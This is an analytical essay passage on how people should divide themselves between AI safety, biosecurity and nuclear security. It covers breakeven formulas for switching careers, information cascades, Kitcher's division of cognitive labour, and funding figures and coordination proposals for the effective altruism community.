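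Under Cotra's middle estimates of the risks, and assuming that 1,450 people work on AI safety, AI safety work is worth 1.4 times as much as biosecurity work for a specialist with typical personal fit for both fields. If she needs two years of retraining, she breaks even after about six years. If she also remained 15% less productive than a typical colleague in AI, the ratio would fall from 1.4 to 1.19 and she would need about ten years. A small permanent loss of productivity can therefore matter as much as the retraining.

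The case for moving is stronger for a typical nuclear specialist. If nuclear war poses a 1% existential risk and AI a 25% risk, and she would be typical in AI safety too, she would do at least five times as much good there. She would break even in less than two and a half years, even with two years of retraining. But a nuclear expert who is four times as productive as a typical colleague would gain much less by moving. She could do as little as 1.25 times as much good in AI safety, in which case she would need eight years to break even.

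A short horizon can also raise g. If AI systems become dangerous within three years, people have only that long to prepare, so a year of AI safety work now could be worth far more than usual. If that raised the biologist's g from 2 to 3, she should move after all. This argument is stronger for policy than for technical research, because someone who needs two years to become useful at research would miss most of that time.

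Most people don't know how long they have. If a biologist thinks three years and 20 years are equally likely, she can use the average, 11.5 years, in the formula, as long as g is the same in both cases. She should then move if g is above about 1.16. The three-year case affects the answer little because most of her expected work falls in the 20-year case.

### What she might gain

AI safety seems to be short of people with years of experience in policy and management, and a former official brings some of that experience. She may even be more productive in AI than in her old field if few of her new colleagues have worked in government. This advantage will shrink as more officials make the same move.

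Learning about AI may also make her more useful if she returns to her old field. Suppose she spends five years in AI and then goes back to biosecurity for 15 years, 20% more productive than she would have been. That gain equals three years of her present work, twice the 1.5 years she would lose by retraining for two years at a quarter of her usual output. But what she learned might be out of date by then, or AI systems might do the work it would have helped her with.

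Some work uses knowledge of both AI and nuclear or biological risks, so a specialist can start on it with very little retraining. In *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, Gross encourages nuclear specialists to work with AI safety researchers on automated early-warning systems, which could leave leaders too little time to think in a crisis. A biologist can test whether AI models help people make pathogens. Even a small gain justifies such a move, because the specialist loses almost nothing by making it.

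Nuclear experts have moved to related topics before. When arms control lost its central place in security debates after the Cold War, some scholars turned to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries and terrorists. According to Gross, this kept funding coming in during the 1990s and 2000s while the wider field shrank. They could switch easily because the new work required much the same knowledge of weapons and treaties.

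### What the old field loses

When a specialist leaves, her old field also loses knowledge she never wrote down. An inspector, for example, learns from experience what a normal missile base looks like and how her foreign counterparts behave when they have something to hide. She can teach this to a colleague working beside her, but it is hard to put in a manual.

Nuclear arms control lost its main training ground when the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Gross argues that such treaties trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats, whose skills have no obvious substitute in peacetime. As these people retire, rebuilding the capacity will take years. He also expects the problem to compound, because a country with fewer experts will find it harder to negotiate the next treaty, and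 without a treaty it will train fewer experts.

Gross's argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much expertise has been lost or how long it would take to replace. Evidence from the US nuclear workforce is only indirect, because most of these staff don't work on arms control. McAllister reports that the Air Force lost experienced civilian nuclear experts in the 2025 staff cuts, which left gaps in knowledge and more work for military staff. A 2022 RAND study found that many parts of the American nuclear workforce had fewer people in mid-career than near the start or the end. There may be too few people ready to replace the oldest when they leave.

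McAllister recommends recording what retiring experts know and recruiting people with transferable skills from other fields. If employers do both well, the nuclear field can replace some of the people it loses to AI.

The switching formula can include the cost to the old field. If a specialist's departure destroys knowledge worth c years of her present output, g has to be greater than

(H + c − a × L) ÷ (H − L)

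For a biologist with ten years left and two years of retraining, a loss c worth three years of her output raises the lowest acceptable g from 1.19 to 1.56. For a junior analyst in a post that many others want, c is close to zero. Juniors also have more years left to benefit from retraining, so they are usually better candidates for a move than senior technical experts. A senior official can be an exception if most of what she knows is about government and colleagues can take over her work.

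Society also benefits when some specialists stay in their field, though the specialists themselves may not. Myers describes a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists divide their time between a technology people want now and one they may want later. By the time demand shifts, somebody else may have improved on a scientist's early work and taken most of the reward, so scientists spend less time on the second technology than would be best for everyone. Myers points out that the difficulty of changing fields partly corrects this by keeping some people in subjects that may become valuable again.

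Arms control verification may be such a subject. If the United States and Russia return to arms control in 2030, they will need inspectors immediately, but hardly anyone will have had a reason to train as one in the meantime. Donors could employ 20 verification specialists at about $140,000 each for a total of $2.8 million a year, or 6–9% of what philanthropy now spends on nuclear security. Whether that is a good use of the money depends on how likely new talks are and whether the specialists can keep their skills without inspections to carry out.

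## Why do communities crowd into one risk, and how could they divide the work better?

People crowd into one risk partly because they copy each other and follow pay and status, and partly because they are responding to the same evidence. They could divide the work better if they knew how many others were changing fields and which fields they were entering. Without that knowledge, too many people can move into a small field when they are urged to leave a crowded one.

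### The shift towards AI

In 2019, effective altruist donors gave about $41 million to biosecurity and $40 million to AI safety, according to Benjamin Todd's rough figures in *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*. But about 430 of the movement's most engaged members worked on AI, compared with 96 on biosecurity. AI had about half of the movement's combined money and labour for catastrophic risks.

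By 2024 Todd thought the share was over 60%, as he wrote in a comment on *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*. That was an impression rather than a count, and it included problems that AI makes worse, such as AI-assisted biological attacks.

Coefficient Giving and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* give more recent figures.

| Donors and year | AI ($ million) | Biosecurity ($ million) | AI ÷ biosecurity |
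|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist donors, 2019 | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | 168 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 351 | 65 | 5.4 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over 1,000 expected | Over 150 by September | About 4–7 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 29 | 2.6 | 11 |

Most of the change at Coefficient had happened by 2024. Since then its AI grants have grown about sixfold and its biosecurity grants at least fivefold, so AI safety is hardly more crowded relative to biosecurity than it was two years ago. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has narrowed its giving more. It used to support a wider range of work, including work on nuclear war, but in 2025 it gave about $161,000, or 0.5% of its total, to catastrophic risks other than AI and biology. Some of the groups it had funded for years have also switched to AI.

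Support for work on different risks varies much less than funding does. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report about 1,850 responses from people in the effective altruism movement. About 70% rated AI a top or near-top priority, and 62% said the same of biosecurity. The gap was wider for the top rating alone, which 35% gave to AI and 15% to biosecurity. Since 2022, ratings have risen only for AI and animal welfare, while those for nuclear security have been falling since 2020.

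The movement's main source of career advice, 80,000 Hours, has also shifted toward AI. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. It thought companies might build such systems by 2030, and that people had only a short time to influence them before laws and norms became fixed. It planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and acknowledged that this would make other fields more neglected. It suggested that somebody else start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

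### Copying other people

Suppose everyone in a community has some private evidence about which field needs them more, such as a few conversations or a trial project, and this evidence is right 60% of the time. Ann chooses first and joins AI because her evidence favours it. Bob's evidence also favours AI, so he joins too. Carol's evidence favours biosecurity, but she can infer from Ann's and Bob's choices that their evidence favoured AI. She is outnumbered two to one, so she joins AI as well. Dan learns nothing from Carol's choice, because she would have joined AI whatever her evidence was. If his own evidence favours biosecurity, he is also outnumbered two to one, so he joins AI either way. The same is true of everyone after him, so hundreds of people could end up in AI because of the evidence two people had.

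Economists call this an information cascade. If each person's evidence is right with probability p, the chance that the cascade settles on the right choice is

p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. For p = 60%, that is 69%. If 100 people had pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would have been right about 98% of the time. On average, fewer than four people act on their own evidence before the copying starts.

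Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a more extreme case. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and 99 of them have evidence that restaurant B is better. But the one who prefers A arrives first, and A had a very slightly better reputation to begin with, so all 100 eat at A, even though nobody has made a mistake in reasoning. Banerjee also mentions researchers who follow the crowd by choosing a "hot" topic.

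The model fits effective altruism only partly. Carol could see what Ann and Bob did but not why, whereas effective altruists publish long explanations of their choices, so readers can weigh the evidence themselves. Diminishing returns also work against a cascade, because as more people work on AI safety, a newcomer needs less evidence in favour of biosecurity to justify choosing it. But she has to know how many people already work on AI safety. Copying is more likely among people who notice only that everyone they respect is moving to AI.

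Published opinions can also be less independent than they look. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk surveyed the attendees and published 59 responses. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. A critic said that the organisers had invited people who already shared many views, and had circulated memos promoting this priority. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. If the critic is even partly right, the survey is much weaker evidence than 59 independent opinions would be.

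### Pay, status and secrecy

People who know that biosecurity needs them may still prefer AI. Tyler John, who suspects that too many people have left other catastrophic risks for AI, blames bad incentives. AI work has higher status, and the experience helps people get other jobs. He admits that social pressure, better pay and the excitement of a fast-moving field affected his own choices more than the strength of the arguments about extinction.

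John also accepted that secrecy has held back recruitment and training in biosecurity, where specialists avoid describing the worst dangers in public in case they give somebody ideas. He agreed that weak recruitment and publicity were probably the biggest reason for the imbalance. Secrecy also encourages people to copy experts' choices of what to work on, since they can't read why the experts fear a certain kind of pathogen and have little else to go on.

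The remedy depends on why people crowd into one risk. Better information would stop them copying each other by mistake, but it won't persuade many of them to take a large pay cut.

### Perhaps the evidence is good

People also converge when they have all seen the same strong evidence. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient's president, says she now expects transformative AI sooner than she used to because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of AI companies and her own daily use of the technology. Others can check most of this evidence themselves, so they could reach the same view without copying her.

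The history of the shift gives some support to this explanation. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016, long before most of the money arrived. Cascades also tend to be fragile, because they start on so little evidence that, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues, even a small piece of public news can reverse one. Yet ratings of AI have risen steadily in the movement's surveys, including after the collapse of FTX cut the movement's funding. That is a weak test, though, because most of the news about AI since then has made it look more important.

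Pedersen and Moss also found that highly engaged members rate AI higher than less engaged ones do. The highly engaged members may have thought about the arguments for longer, or they may just have more friends who work on AI.

Even if people are right that AI is the biggest risk, too many of them will go into that field if they ignore how many others are acting on the same belief.

### How researchers divide themselves between methods

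Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how a scientific community should divide itself between rival methods, and whether its members would divide that way if each followed their own interests.

An example with invented numbers illustrates his argument. Ten researchers want to find the structure of a molecule. Exactly one of two methods will work, and they think there is a 70% chance that it is method A and a 30% chance that it is method B. Each researcher who uses the right method has a 50% chance of finding the structure.

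| Researchers using A | Researchers using B | Chance that somebody finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70% |
| 7 | 3 | 96% |
| 6 | 4 | 97% |
| 0 | 10 | 30% |

If ten people all choose method A, the one most likely to work, they have a 30% chance of failing together. The best split puts four of them on method B, even though it probably won't work, because the tenth person on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success, while the first person on B adds 15 points.

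Researchers who want fame come close to this split without anyone planning it. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the right method is equally likely to be the discoverer. When all ten use A, each has a 7% chance of the prize, but someone who switches to B alone has a 15% chance. People gain by switching until seven use A and three use B. Kitcher concluded that a group of fame-seekers can do better than a group of people who each care only about the truth. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* raises the objection that fame-seekers might fake their results.

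The philosopher Michael Strevens developed the argument by looking at science's custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He thought the custom was mostly good because it discourages people from joining a project that is likely to finish second, and society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing.

In Kitcher's model, a crowded method becomes less attractive because more people compete for one prize. Credit is unlikely to spread people across existential risks this way, because nobody can tell which catastrophes a field has prevented, so there is no prize for success. People get pay and status based on their topic and employer, and donors have been making AI safety more attractive as it grows.

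Existential risks also differ from rival methods because people have to deal with every risk. Once someone has found the molecule's structure with one method, the other is no longer needed, but preventing an AI takeover doesn't by itself prevent an engineered pandemic. The case for dividing people between risks therefore depends more on diminishing returns than on hedging. Hedging is a better argument for variety within a field, such as funding several approaches to AI alignment when nobody knows which will work.

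Kevin Zollman studied how long a community should keep pursuing a variety of approaches. In his simulations, scientists test two options and share their results with their contacts. When everybody hears every result immediately, a few unlucky early ones can make the whole group abandon the better option. Groups with fewer links take longer to agree but choose correctly more often. Stubborn people can also help, because they keep testing an option after others have given up, though a group that is both stubborn and isolated may take far too long to agree. His argument is weaker for existential risks, because his scientists learn from their results, while a biosecurity team that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1% will never observe the difference.

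Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon raised a more basic objection to Kitcher's and Strevens's models, which assume that each scientist knows how many people are working on every project and how a project's chance of success depends on that number. Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that even a slight weakening of these two assumptions changes how the models behave. In the example above, if all ten researchers are using A and each switches to B without knowing that the others will too, their chance of success falls from 70% to 30%.

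Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists exploring a landscape without a map, where height represents the importance of a line of research. Some ignore everyone else, some follow earlier discoveries, and some, called mavericks, avoid approaches that others have tried. Followers did worse than scientists working alone, and mavericks did much better than either. However, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, identified errors in the work and argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. The simulations are therefore poor evidence that people should choose neglected fields as a general rule.

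### When too many people answer a call

The same lack of information can turn good advice into bad advice. If biosecurity is three times as tractable as AI safety, and Cotra's middle estimates of the risks are right, 84 of the 1,100 people in AI safety should move to biosecurity. The table shows the effect of more people moving, assuming logarithmic returns and that everyone who moves does useful work.

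| People who move | Value of the next person in AI safety, divided by their value in biosecurity | Total effect, as an equivalent change in AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | None |
| 84 | 1 | 24 more |
| 185 | 1.6 | About none |
| 400 | 3.3 | 154 fewer |

If 400 people answered the call, an extra person would do about 3.3 times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity, and the community would lose about seven times as much as it would have gained if the right number had moved.

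Many people probably couldn't move into biosecurity at once, because few jobs are open and most people wait for an offer before they resign. Students don't face this limit, so hundreds of them could read the same advice, spend years training, and find out how many others had done the same only when they applied for jobs.

In experiments, people sometimes avoid crowding without coordinating. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked groups to decide, without talking, whether to enter a market with room for a limited number of them. The number who entered came so close to the limit that he thought it looked like magic. But the players knew the limit and the pay-offs exactly, which nobody choosing a career does.

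People are more likely to crowd into a competition when success depends on skill. In experiments that Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo described in 1999, the highest-ranked entrants shared $50 and each of the others lost $10. More people entered when rank depended on answering questions or solving puzzles than when it depended on chance. The excess was largest when the players had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seemed to forget that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. A call for exceptional people to found biosecurity projects could also attract too many, because each reader may compare herself with the average person in AI safety instead of with the others who will answer.

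Training delays can turn a single overshoot into a cycle of surpluses and shortages. In the 1970s Richard Freeman argued that this happened to American engineers. High starting salaries attracted students, who graduated together about four years later and pushed salaries down. Fewer students then chose engineering, which led to the next shortage. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen later disputed this, finding that students judged their future prospects reasonably well and that changes in the demand for engineers explained most of the swings. Even sensible students can't foresee such changes, and demand for biosecurity staff depends heavily on one funder's plans.

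### Publishing target shares

A community could publish how it wants to divide its resources, so that people can see which fields have too little. Todd tried this by comparing the actual split in 2019 with the split a group of the movement's leaders wanted in 2020. The leaders wanted AI to get 28% of resources, up from 13%, and biosecurity to get 9%, up from 8%. On those figures, moving into AI was the right correction.

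Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* asked 25 leaders a similar question. On average they wanted 26.8% of the movement's money to go to AI and 8.2% to biosecurity, almost the same as four years earlier. AI's actual share has risen greatly since 2019 and is now probably over 40% of what Coefficient commits. Taken literally, the targets would now favour moving money out of AI. But the leaders might well choose a higher figure for AI today, given how fast it has advanced.

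The targets are also unreliable. The leaders had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and their answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%. Rethink Priorities warned readers against deferring to the results. A commenter on Todd's post thought the movement's leaders no longer deserved such deference after FTX collapsed. If the leaders have been copying each other, publishing their average answer will spread any mistake they share.

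People also need accurate figures on how work is divided among the risks. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first reported a steady fall in grants since 2022, then added more data and warned that it affected some of the conclusions. Someone who changed careers because of the first version could have done so for no good reason.

A target is safest when people can see how many places are left. If a website said that biosecurity needed 84 more people and lowered the number as each one found a job, the eighty-fifth person would know not to move. A rougher method would be to call only for people with some relevant background, chosen so that about 84 qualify. Even a lottery would work fairly well. If each of the 1,100 people moved with a probability of 7.6%, the number of movers would nearly always fall between about 65 and 105.

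Communities could also collect opinions before people hear what others think. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) describes one remedy, which is to make the first few people act as "guinea pigs" who use only their own evidence, so that everyone after them can learn from what they do. Those first few may make worse choices as a result. Asking newcomers to write down their own estimates of each risk before they read anyone else's would require less sacrifice. Estimates are also more informative than career choices. If one person thinks there is a 45% chance that biosecurity needs her more and another thinks the chance is 5%, both may join AI safety, and their jobs wouldn't show the difference.

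### Advisers who spread people out

A career adviser talks to hundreds of people, so she knows more about where they are going than any one of them does. Kitcher assumed that his scientists had this information, and in practice an adviser can supply it. If ten similar generalists ask her for advice in a month, she can suggest biosecurity to the one or two who suit it best instead of giving all ten the same answer.

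80,000 Hours was well placed to do this, but its shift in focus to AI makes that harder. It still lists jobs in other fields on its job board, but has a higher bar for including them. A separate careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security would fill part of the gap. But it would have its own bias, because an organisation that exists to recruit for one field has little reason to turn people away when that field is full.

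Untanglerfish, a commenter on the announcement, proposed that 80,000 Hours promise to return to its broader work if, for example, AI investment fell below a certain amount or models failed to reach some benchmark by 2030. Such a promise would protect other fields if AI progress stalled, but not if progress stayed fast and AI safety became overcrowded anyway, which currently looks more likely. 80,000 Hours could address crowding directly by promising to broaden its advice once AI safety had, say, 15 times as many people as biosecurity.

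If an adviser recommends a job because it suits the community, even though another would suit the person better, the adviser should say so. Having everyone depend on one adviser would also be risky, because a single wrong estimate would then misdirect the whole community.

### Funders who adjust last

A large funder can make up for poor coordination among other donors by waiting to see where they give and then filling the gaps. Suppose it wants biosecurity to receive $200 million in a year. If other donors give $50 million, the funder gives $150 million. If they give $100 million, the funder gives $100 million and spends the rest elsewhere. Biosecurity gets $200 million in both cases.

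But the large funder also cancels out small donors' good judgement. If a small donor correctly thinks that biosecurity deserves more and gives $10 million, the funder gives $10 million less, and the donor has effectively paid for whatever the funder supports next, which may well be AI safety. The outcome is only as good as the large funder's targets. Partly for this reason, Todd suggested in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* that $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same money added to Coefficient. A commenter doubted this because the new foundation might fund many things that Coefficient would have funded anyway.

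Coefficient argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. A funder could reduce the harm from waiting by promising several years of basic support to good groups in every field, and holding back only part of its budget to correct the balance between fields at the end of each year. People can't move between fields as quickly as money can, so the funder would also need to say early which kinds of jobs it expects to pay for.
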